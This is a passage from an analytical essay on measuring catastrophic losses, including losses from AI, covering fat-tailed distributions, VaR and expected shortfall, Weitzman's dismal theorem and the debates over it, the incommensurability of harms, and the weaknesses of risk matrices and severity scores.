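| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
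| Deaths in pandemics | Below 1 |

Returns on shares and other traded assets usually have a finite average, which helps explain why ES works better for market risk than it would for most of the losses in the table.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because only the largest losses carry information about the tail. In a common method, the Hill estimator, an analyst takes the k largest losses and compares each with the smallest of them:

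estimated index = 1 / (average of ln(loss / smallest of the k losses))

The k losses are typically the top 1% to 5% of the data, so a bank with 500 recorded losses would use 5 to 25 of them. If 25 losses give an estimate of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.18 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.25, so the bank could not tell whether its average loss was finite.

Some of the same doubt remains even with much larger datasets. The operational loss estimates use more than 40,000 losses from many banks. Six of the eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

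### Why pooling can add risk

If the tail index is below 1, firms that share their losses can all end up worse off, even when the losses are independent.

The effect is easiest to calculate for two firms with an index of 1/2. Each faces an independent loss, X₁ or X₂, of at least $1 million. With amounts in millions of dollars and x above 2,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 2√(x − 1) / x

P(2X₁ > x) = √(2 / x)

The first formula describes the two losses combined, and the second describes a single loss doubled, which is what the firms would face if their losses were always identical. The first probability is higher for every x.

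Each firm alone has a 99% VaR of $10 billion. If the firms pool their losses and split them equally, the VaR of the pool is about $40 billion, or $20 billion per firm. A capital rule based on VaR would therefore require twice as much capital from the firms if they shared their risks.

Each firm now has two chances of being hit by a giant loss, though it pays only half of any loss that occurs. A loss must therefore be twice as large to cost the firm as much as before. But with an index of 1/2, a loss twice as large is only 1.4 times rarer, which doesn't make up for the second chance. When n firms pool their losses, each firm's VaR at very high confidence levels changes by a factor of about

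n^(1/τ − 1)

For 100 firms, an index of 0.8 roughly triples each firm's VaR, while an index of 2 cuts it to a tenth.

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) raised this problem for banks, which were then building their own models of operational risk. Chen and colleagues later proved the stronger result that, for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, pooling raises the VaR at every confidence level, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should refuse to pool.

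They also proved that this can't happen at every level when the average loss is finite, as it always is when losses are capped. But if each loss in the example is capped at $1 trillion, pooling still raises the combined 99% VaR from $20 billion to $40 billion, while lowering the combined 99% ES from $380 billion to about $360 billion. A regulator would therefore discourage the firms from pooling if it used VaR and mildly encourage them to pool if it used ES.

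In Chen and colleagues' model of a market, firms with such losses do not share them with each other, but they may gain by passing them to outsiders who have no such losses and tolerate risk better. This favours catastrophe bonds over mutual insurance among AI developers, at least for losses small enough for investors to cover. Making developers share liability, as US nuclear operators do, could still be worthwhile because it gives victims more money to claim, even if it doesn't reduce any developer's own risk.

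### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found a similar problem for society as a whole. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption for people living about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those people might be, because an extra unit is worth more to poorer people.

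Let consumption today be 1, let C be consumption in the future, and write Y for ln C. Weitzman starts with a utility function in which an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η again measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. The worth of an extra unit therefore grows without limit as C approaches zero. The amount that people today should give up is

price = β × average of e^(−ηY)

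where β discounts the future. He then assumes that Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a scale factor that says how widely outcomes spread. If Z is normally distributed and s is known, the price is β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), an ordinary finite number.

But s is unknown, so an analyst has to estimate it from n past observations and a prior belief in which the probability of a large s falls in proportion to s^(−k). This uncertainty fattens the tail. Suppose a normally distributed quantity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The chance that it falls below −12 is about 16 in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the standard deviation is 3. Under a single normal distribution with the same overall variance, the chance would be 0.04 in a million, 400 times lower.

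With only two possible values of s, the tail is fatter than before but still falls fast enough for the price to be finite. In Weitzman's model, s has no upper limit, and the probability of a very low Y falls only as a power, in proportion to |Y|^(−(n + k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, as e^(η|Y|). With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product of the two is 0.05 at Y = −10, about 23,000 at Y = −20 and more than 10^18 at Y = −40. The average is therefore infinite. More observations raise n, so the exponential overtakes the power at a lower Y, but the average remains infinite for any finite n.

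An infinite price is no guide to policy, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which civilisation ends. He derives D from a price λ on the loss of civilisation, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person. This price resembles the value of a statistical life. For η = 2,

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

In its exact form, the dismal theorem is that the price of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

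The same assumptions give the share of consumption that society would pay to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that ends civilisation:

share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Price on the loss of civilisation (λ) | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure himself. A λ of 100 roughly matches what people pay to protect their own lives, and he suspects that it is much too low for a whole civilisation. The answer therefore depends on a price that nobody knows how to measure. He advises economists to study the worst outcomes more closely and to admit how much their results depend on assumptions about those outcomes. He does not conclude that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention.

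### Does an infinite price imply infinite spending?

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected that the theorem concerns only the first unit that people save for the future. Millner (2013) explains their argument in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. If future consumption might be zero, the first unit saved is infinitely valuable. But once people have saved something, future consumption can't fall below that amount, so the value of saving more is finite.

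For example, suppose that η is 2, that people do not discount the future, and that future consumption will equal today's with probability 99.9% and will otherwise be zero. The best amount to save is about 6% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption were one in a million, it would be about 0.6%. Both amounts are sensible, even though the first unit saved is infinitely valuable in each case.

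Millner accepts the mathematics but questions the assumption that people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions makes a climate catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. He therefore assumes that spending only changes the probabilities. Suppose the probability of a temperature rise T falls in proportion to T^(−g) when T is large, and that consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ). Expected welfare is finite only if

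g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2 and γ = 2, both from published climate models, η must be below 1.5. Weitzman considered η = 2 plausible, so the theorem can apply to the choice of a policy as well as to the first unit of spending.

The assumption of a safe transfer is at least as doubtful for a lasting loss of control over AI, which could make savings worthless.

### How fat is the tail, and how bad is zero consumption?

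Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that the dismal theorem depends on unusual assumptions. He compared the problem to deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then add those that happen once in 1,000 years, then even rarer ones. Usually the best distance soon stops changing. Under the theorem it would keep growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, and no distance would be enough.

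To test whether economic disasters have such a tail, Nordhaus examined 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls in output of more than 50% over ten years made up about 1% of his observations. He estimated the tail index at about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for the worst ones. With an index of 3, the price of future consumption would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's behaviour normally suggests.

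This is useful evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but weaker evidence about a worldwide catastrophe, because a country in ruins could usually still trade with others and receive aid from them. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case to which the theorem clearly applied, but that analysts should stay alert for one, and he mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities.

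His other objection is to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. But real societies accept very small risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argued that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to have unlimited value. With a limit, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, suppose an extra unit is worth 1/C², up to a limit of 100, where C is consumption as a share of today's level. If consumption otherwise stays at today's level, a 10% chance that it falls to a fifth of that level gives an average value of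 3.4, while a 1% chance that it falls to zero gives only about 2. Without the limit, the second average would be infinite.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections. He wrote that an economist can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but the result is a very large number whose size depends on how she does it. In the example above, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 would raise the second average from 2 to about 101.

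Weitzman also doubted that people could wait to learn how bad climate change was and then correct course. About 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years. With AI, whether people can correct course depends on the harm. A company can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but a permanent loss of control is irreversible by definition.

### Which objections survive?

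Millner concluded that the objections about the first unit of spending and the fatness of the tail are valid only for Weitzman's original model. Reasonable changes to that model can give the same result. For instance, even if physics limits how much the planet can warm by a given date, consumption could reach zero at some temperature below that limit.

He thinks the objection to the utility function still holds. He suggests a function that in effect adds an amount, ν, to consumption, so that an extra unit has a finite value even when consumption is zero. In one of his fat-tailed examples, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the value of ν makes much less difference.

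The choice of ν is partly moral, because it expresses how bad society considers a catastrophe to be. Asking individuals might not settle it. Millner shows that even if every person puts a finite value on the worst outcome, the total across a population can be infinite when some people are extremely averse to risk. But he also cites a proof that if the badness of outcomes has a limit, events below some probability, which depends on that limit, cannot reverse the ranking of two policies.

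Researchers have since tested the theorem by estimating tail indices. *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022) applies this method to the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it when the discount rate was low, and a collection of previously published estimates gave it qualified support. Because such a test estimates the tail from the output of economists' models, its results are only as reliable as those models.

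### What limits a loss from AI?

In 2009 Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of catastrophes that might be comparable to the worst climate change. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Advanced AI is more like climate change, because there are few past observations and no established theory for estimating how large the losses could be.

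Losses from AI still have a limit, because people can't lose more than everything they value. The averages are therefore finite, but they depend on where the analyst sets the limit. The next table uses the Pareto distribution from the first example, with an index of 0.8, and limits based on amounts discussed in earlier sections.

| Cap on the loss | What the cap represents | Average loss | 99.9% ES |
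|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Everything one developer owns | $40 million | $21 billion |
| $410 trillion | Everyone alive, at $50,000 per life | $260 million | $241 billion |
| $41 quadrillion | Everyone alive, at $5 million per life | $659 million | $641 billion |
| $6,800 quadrillion | 1,000 future generations of Americans, at $20 million per life | $1.8 billion | $1.8 trillion |

An accountant can look up the cap on a developer's losses, but the cap on society's losses depends on disputed judgments about the value of a life and whether future people count. Multiplying the value of a life by 100 multiplies the average loss by only about 2.5, because losses near the cap are so rare.

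Uncertainty about the tail index does far more damage. The next table keeps the cap at $41 quadrillion and changes only the index.

| Tail index | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $100 billion | $44 trillion |
| 0.8 | $5.6 billion | $641 billion |
| 1.2 | $316 million | $1.9 billion |

A bank with 500 losses might obtain a confidence interval that contains all three indices. VaR did not depend on the cap, but it varies more than 300-fold with the index.

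The evidence on the tail of AI losses is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues collected 31 losses to check their insurance prices, but these are unsuitable for estimating a tail index because most of the large ones did not involve AI agents. The closest comparisons are cyber losses, with an index of 0.6 to 0.7, and pandemic deaths, with an index below 1. Those estimates predate today's AI systems, which could change the distribution in more than one way.

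If AI made cyberattacks twice as frequent without changing the distribution of their sizes, VaR at high confidence levels would almost triple, given an index of 0.65. AI could also lower the index if it made the largest attacks more common relative to small ones, for example by helping attackers write computer worms. Better defences could raise the index. An analyst would need many large losses to detect either change.

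The cap can also determine which safeguard looks better. Suppose the index is 0.8, one safeguard prevents every loss below $1 billion, and another prevents half of all losses above $1 billion. The first saves about $12 million a year on average. For a developer that can lose at most the $10 billion it owns, the second saves only about $8 million a year, so the first is better. For a society with a cap of $1,000 trillion, the second is better because it saves about $150 million a year.

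## Are some harms impossible to compare with money?

The calculations so far require every harm to have a dollar value, even if nobody knows what it is. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that deaths, rights and certain other things have one. If they are right, better surveys and longer records won't reveal a dollar value for these things, because none exists.

People who call a harm "impossible to price" may mean that it is hard to price, that it shares no unit with money, or that nobody can rank it against money at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang separates the last two. In the terms of Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, two values are incommensurable if no single unit measures both, so that nobody can say how much more one is worth than the other. Two items are incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them.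 (Other philosophers use the two words differently.)

Incommensurable things can still be ranked. Chang's *Hard Choices* compares a slice of apple pie with a lifetime achievement. No unit measures what each adds to a person's life, but the achievement clearly adds more. Chang also insists that every comparison is made in some respect, so two AI incidents might be comparable in insured losses but not in overall harm to society.

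The distinction matters because expected loss and expected shortfall (ES) need a common unit, while value-at-risk (VaR) needs only a ranking. Suppose that in a given year there is a 0.75% chance of a cyberattack costing $20 billion, a 0.75% chance of an AI-run deception campaign that destroys trust in a national election, and otherwise no loss. The 99% VaR is the less severe of the two events, so if they can't be ranked, there is no 99% VaR.

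### The small-improvement argument

Chang's main evidence that some pairs resist the usual ranking is the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two harms above, with overall harm to the country as the respect that matters, it runs as follows:

1. The campaign is neither worse nor less bad than the $20 billion attack.
2. A $19 billion attack is less bad than a $20 billion attack.
3. The $19 billion attack is still not less bad than the campaign.
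4. If the campaign and the $20 billion attack were equally bad, the $19 billion attack would have to be less bad than the campaign, which contradicts step 3.
5. So the campaign is not worse than the $20 billion attack, less bad than it or equally bad.

If the campaign had an exact price, step 1 would make that price $20 billion, and step 3 would require it to be no more than $19 billion.

One reply is that the campaign has an exact price that people don't know. Chang answers with cases in which the person choosing is the authority on how the options compare. Someone who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year may find neither less painful, even after one of them is made slightly milder. This answer is weaker for the deception campaign, because nobody has such authority over harm to a whole country. Chang adds that people can be certain enough to act without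 knowing that they are right, but she accepts that this becomes harder as the stakes rise.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases are vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be indeterminate which of the two harms is worse. Chang thinks the items in such cases are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains her argument as a chain of small steps. An attack costing $812 is clearly less bad than the campaign, so the two are comparable. If the cost rises a dollar at a time, and one dollar can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then the $20 billion attack must be comparable with the campaign too. A weakness of this argument is that similar reasoning would show that losing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

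On any of these views except the one that blames simple ignorance, an analyst can at best give a range. She might judge the campaign clearly worse than a $5 billion attack and clearly less bad than a $100 billion one. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not shrink to a point as she collected more data.

A regulator can still make a defensible choice within the range by picking an option that is no worse than the others. But a series of such choices can leave the country with a worse risk than it started with. Suppose the regulator lets a developer replace a system that risks the $19 billion attack with one that risks the campaign, and later replace that with one that risks the $20 billion attack at the same probability. The last system is worse than the first, even though neither replacement was worse than the system before it. Broome's answer for individuals is to treat the first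 choice as settled. A regulator could do the same by comparing each new system with every earlier one, not just the latest.

### The moral case against pricing

A different objection is that pricing some harms is wrong even if an analyst could do it. Elizabeth Anderson (1993) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that cost-benefit analysis misses their proper place in public life by treating them as if they were. The problem is clearest with rights. If a company knows that each act of discrimination by its hiring system will bring an $8,000 fine, it can treat the fine as a fee and commit as many violations as it finds profitable.

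Anderson has also argued that some comparisons serve no purpose. In her view, someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods. She also points out that most people who refuse to sell a friendship rank it above the money. Similarly, someone who says that no sum could make up for human extinction ranks human survival above any amount of money.

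Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, object that prices hide the circumstances of a harm. Skiing downhill for a day, working in construction for a day and drinking about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old US limit each carry a risk of death of slightly less than one in a million. Skiers choose their risk, builders often accept theirs under economic pressure, and nobody agrees to arsenic in the water supply. Most people think the government has a stronger duty to act on the arsenic, but a value of a statistical life (VSL) gives all three risks the same price.

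Adding up prices also hides who bears the harm. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million per death. At that value, a loss distribution treats 100 deaths among hospital patients the same as $1.42 billion in lost profits. And because willingness to pay depends on income, the recorded loss is smaller when the victims are poorer.

Heinzerling and Ackerman add that people answer differently as consumers and as citizens. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would ski there if someone built it. Their spending on lift tickets would have been a poor predictor of their votes.

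Analysts can meet some of these objections and still put prices on harms. They can use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, raise it for risks that people have not accepted, and add a separate table of who gains and who loses. Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis, accepts that concern for the worst-off could justify a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, though only in compelling cases.

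The objection about rights is harder to answer. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein (2020) propose measuring moral values by what people would pay to protect them, because people are worse off when others violate values they care about. But they concede that this loss is not the main reason to protect those values. If the public stopped caring whether hiring systems discriminate, its willingness to pay would fall to zero, but applicants rejected through discrimination would be wronged just as much.

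### Does every safety decision imply a price?

The standard reply to the moral case is that governments cannot avoid pricing lives. Whenever a regulator accepts or rejects a safeguard, anyone can divide the safeguard's cost by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, as Chevalier did for asteroid defence. Accepting the safeguard implies that preventing a death is worth at least that much, and rejecting it implies that preventing a death is worth no more than that. The American Prospect's *Choice Cuts* presents the case for doing these calculations openly, which is that officials who appeal to safety or fairness then have to be specific, and the public can check whether the trade-offs match what it wants.

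This is a good argument for transparency but a weak argument that a true exchange rate exists. Suppose a regulator requires a $50 million safeguard that prevents ten expected deaths and rejects a $200 million safeguard that would also prevent ten. Its decisions imply a price between $5 million and $20 million per life, whether it values each life at exactly $8 million, has no exact value in mind, or chose by tossing a coin.

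Implied prices also depend on the analyst's assumptions. Parman (2017), in *Regulation of Markets*, describes an attempt to infer from an $80 million ejection system for a bomber how much the US Air Force valued its pilots. The system would have saved one to three lives a year, and the implied value was at least $1.17 million to $9 million per pilot.

Some widely quoted figures are not implied prices, because nobody agreed to pay them. Heinzerling and Ackerman reproduce a list of pollution controls for paper mills whose costs range from zero to $99 billion for each year of life saved. The US government had never proposed any of these controls, though critics of regulation used such lists as proof of absurd spending.

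Comparing costs is more persuasive when both safeguards prevent the same kind of harm. If a government spends $80 million on a safeguard that costs $40 million per death prevented, it saves two people. The same money would save 40 people if spent on a safeguard that costs $2 million per death prevented. This criticism doesn't require putting a dollar value on a death, because it only compares how many deaths the same $80 million would prevent.

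A government can also adopt a rate without claiming that it is the true one. According to Chang, Aristotle denied that money measures every value but hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes. An official VSL can work this way. It makes decisions consistent and open to challenge, and people who think life has no price can still argue that the figure is too low.

### What happens when an agency stops pricing a harm

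In its analysis of a new rule on gas turbine emissions, released on 12 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two pollutants that can cause early death, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). For its 2024 proposal, the agency had estimated those benefits at up to $670 million, E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports.

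The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason. It wrote that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" and that the health effects had become less certain as emissions fell. It would keep estimating emissions but would not price their effects until it had enough confidence in its models. The EPA was claiming that the harm is hard to price, not that health and money are incommensurable, so the philosophical and moral arguments above don't support its decision.

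Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes that uncertainty is a good reason to leave out the dollar value of deaths. The EPA's earlier analyses had already included ranges and tests of their main assumptions, after decades of outside review. The new analysis still states the industry's costs in dollars, although those are uncertain too, and it covers that uncertainty in six lines. If deaths have no dollar value in the analysis, nobody can weigh them against the costs, which biases the analysis towards weak rules.

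If each prevented death is valued at $14.2 million, a rule that costs $100 million and prevents 50 deaths has a net benefit of $610 million. If the analysis omits the deaths, the rule appears to lose $100 million, as if each death counted for zero. Uncertainty about the number of deaths doesn't justify the omission. If the rule could prevent anywhere from 10 to 90 deaths, its benefits would range from $142 million to about $1.28 billion, so they would exceed its cost even at the low end.

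The EPA could still take health into account by describing the effects in words. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who led the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the EPA has to consider both costs and benefits but that there is no enforceable rule on how to do so. In public debate, though, people can easily cite only the effects that have a dollar value. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, found that the government's figure for the savings from ending limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions left out all the benefits of those limits.

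An agency that objects to pricing lives would do better to report the expected deaths beside the costs. Readers could then see that the rule in the example costs $2 million per death prevented and judge for themselves. SaferAI could do the same with its models of attacks on power companies, which leave out deaths.

### Which AI harms do these arguments reach?

The arguments barely affect the repair bills and ransoms from cyberattacks, which are already measured in money, but they matter for attacks that violate rights. When a hacker publishes patients' therapy records, a court can award each patient a sum, but the award doesn't show that the patient would have sold the records for that amount.

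Deaths from an AI-enabled epidemic may be incommensurable with money, but the two can at least sometimes be compared, since almost everyone would rank 100,000 deaths as worse than a $1 million theft. The moral objections apply fully, because the victims would not have agreed to the risk and many might be poor. These objections are reasons to state the number of deaths and who is likely to die, whether or not the analyst also uses a value of a statistical life (VSL).

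Extinction can also be compared with money, since it is worse than any ordinary financial loss. But this ranking doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. A government could consider extinction worse than losing any sum and still, without putting a price on humanity, refuse to spend $100 billion to reduce its probability by one in a billion.

A lasting loss of control to AI that left people comfortable is a better candidate for a harm that can't be compared with money. Some people would accept AI rule in exchange for much greater wealth, while others would refuse any amount. Someone who couldn't decide might still be undecided if the offer rose by $1,000 a year, as in the small-improvement argument.

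Damage to public knowledge fits the same pattern when the alternative is a large but not enormous financial loss. Heinzerling and Ackerman would have citizens settle such choices through debate and collective decisions instead of adding up what each would pay. That is a workable substitute for a price for most harms, but it is less reliable for damage to public knowledge because deception can distort votes as well as survey answers.

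## Could AI harms share a scale that is not money?

People who refuse to price a death or a loss of public trust may still want to know which AI risks are worst and how large they are in total. To find out, analysts need a scale that lets them rank, add and average harms. Dollars allow all three. The main alternatives are deaths, severity levels and weighted scores.

### Deaths and years of healthy life

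Analysts can count, add and average deaths without a VSL, so expected loss, VaR and ES all work on this scale. The median expert in the forecasting survey described earlier put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. If such an epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the expected loss for 2028 is 300 deaths and the 99% ES is 30,000.

A count of deaths leaves out injuries and illness. Health economists therefore often use years of healthy life lost:

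years lost = deaths × years each person had left + cases × duration × disability weight

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals kills 20 patients who would each have lived another 15 years, and leaves 1,000 others in pain with a weight of 0.2 for six months. The loss is 300 years from the deaths plus 100 years from the pain, or 400 years in total.

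The weight is an exchange rate between harms, since a weight of 0.2 makes five years of pain equal to one lost year of life. The scale also counts a younger person's death as a greater loss, which is disputed. An epidemic that killed 100,000 children with 70 years left to live would count as 7 million lost years, while one that killed 100,000 people with nine years left would count as 900,000. That difference is almost eightfold, much larger than the doubling for children that US regulators withdrew.

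The main weakness of both scales is that they cover only health. A $1 billion theft would count as zero, as would a permanent loss of control to AI in which people lived long, healthy lives. An analyst could convert the theft into about 70 deaths by dividing it by the official VSL of $14.2 million. But this uses the same exchange rate as converting deaths into dollars, so anyone who objects to that conversion should object to this one too.

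### Curves of frequency against deaths

Expected deaths don't show whether people die in one disaster or in many small accidents. Regulators of dams and chemical plants often use a curve that shows the difference. For each number N, the curve gives F(N), the average number of events per year that kill N or more people. The curve is a loss distribution measured in deaths, and adding up F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on gives the expected deaths per year.

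Regulators then draw a limit on the same graph. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule under which the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths may be at most 1 in 100,000, divided by N². The next table compares this rule with one that divides by N.

| Deaths | Limit if divided by N | Dutch limit (divided by N²) |
|---|---|---|
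| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Under the Dutch rule, a disaster ten times larger must be 100 times rarer.

The curves do not always give a ranking. Suppose one AI system causes an accident every 100 years that kills ten people, and another causes an accident every 10,000 years that kills 1,000. Each causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. The first system has the higher curve up to ten deaths, and the second has the higher curve beyond that. To rank them, a regulator has to decide how much worse one accident that kills 1,000 people is than 100 accidents that kill ten people each.

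Regulators differ widely in the risk of death they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The forecast of 0.3% for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 30 billion times the Dutch limit for an accident of that size. The comparison is biased against AI, because the limit applies to nuclear facilities and the forecast covers all human-caused epidemics, with or without AI. Even if AI accounted for only a thousandth of the risk, its share would be 30 million times the limit.

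### FEMA's dollars and the UK's scores

Governments already compare disasters that do different kinds of damage. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) does so in its National Risk Index, which covers 18 natural hazards. For each hazard and county, it calculates

expected yearly loss = exposure × yearly frequency × share lost per event

The index does this separately for buildings, crops and people. According to FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss*, it then counts each death, or every ten injuries, as $11.6 million, so that all three losses share a unit.

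The dollar value assigned to a life can decide which county ranks higher. Suppose one county loses $10 million of buildings a year, and another loses $2 million of buildings and one life. At $7.4 million per life, the value used in an earlier FEMA presentation, the second county's loss is $9.4 million and it ranks lower. At $11.6 million per life, its loss is $13.6 million and it ranks higher.

FEMA's initial approach avoided this conversion. For each hazard, it measured either building damage or harm to people, rescaled each county's figure against those of other counties, and added up the results. This removed the units, but it also treated every hazard as equally serious, although past losses from hurricanes were more than 8,000 times those from volcanoes.

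The finished index also accounts for how vulnerable and resilient each community is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FEMA consistently test how much the results depend on its data and methods, and publish what it finds. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, did not agree.

The British government uses scores in its National Risk Register, which covers malicious attacks as well as accidents and natural disasters. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its effects from 0 to 5. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used the mean of the scores for deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. The Cabinet Office's more recent *Risk assessment methodology* also combines the scores into one overall impact score.

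The British method covers more kinds of harm than FEMA's index. It counts a loss of public confidence as a psychological impact, so officials could score an AI-driven deception campaign that caused such a loss. FEMA's index does not include this kind of loss.

However, the combined score still implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyberattack that officials rated "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Suppose 200 deaths and a cost of £200 million to £1 billion would receive the same score. If officials average the scores, they treat one death as equal to a loss of £1 million to £5 million. Few readers would notice this implied value, whereas anyone can look up and dispute FEMA's $11.6 million per death.

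The scores also have a maximum. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates both a pandemic and a national power cut as catastrophic, the top level, so human extinction could not rank above either. Officials score one scenario for each risk, so the register has no loss distribution from which to calculate ES. For AI, the separate scores would be more useful than the combined one because they would show readers which kinds of harm to expect.

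### Why severity levels cannot be averaged or multiplied

Severity levels show only the order of harms. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse. Any other set of increasing numbers would describe the same order, so a calculation is meaningful only if its result stays the same when the levels are renumbered. Averages do not meet this condition, as the made-up scores below show. The last column replaces levels 1 to 5 with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

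| Event | Deaths | Illness | Disruption | Economy | Psychological | Mean score | Mean with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 2,206 |
| Power cut | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 604 |

The power cut is worse than the epidemic by the original scores, but the new scores reverse that order. Officials could tell which scores are right only if they knew how much worse each level is than the one below, and with that information they would no longer need levels.

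Multiplying scores has the same problem. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and some multiply the two scores. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, likelihood level 2 means a probability of 0.2% to 1%, and level 4 means 5% to 25%. An event at level 4 is therefore between 5 and 125 times as likely as one at level 2, though its score is only twice as high. The publisher Wolters Kluwer found what appears to be the same mistake in safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

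Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. One example is a set of harms whose probability and severity (as a share of the worst possible loss) add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a harm "medium" if either number is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. In this set, every "low" harm has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one.

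| Harm | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

In this group, every harm rated "low" has an expected loss at least as large as every harm rated "medium". Such misrankings can arise when more frequent harms are less severe, which is roughly true of AI harms. Invoice fraud, for example, is far more common than an epidemic but does much less damage per incident.

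A matrix can also put very different risks in the same cell. The lowest British likelihood level covers everything below 0.2%, so a risk of one in 1,000 gets the same level as a risk of one in a billion.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing levels with measured quantities and probability distributions. This works for deaths and repair bills, but nobody has a quantity to replace "level 4" for damage to public trust. Levels are still useful for deciding which risks to examine first, as long as nobody does arithmetic with them.

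### An average severity of 1.85 out of 10

A preprint from June 2026 is an example of how such arithmetic can mislead. It estimates a 12.8% probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. It presents the low severity as a sign that safeguards would limit the damage in most scenarios.

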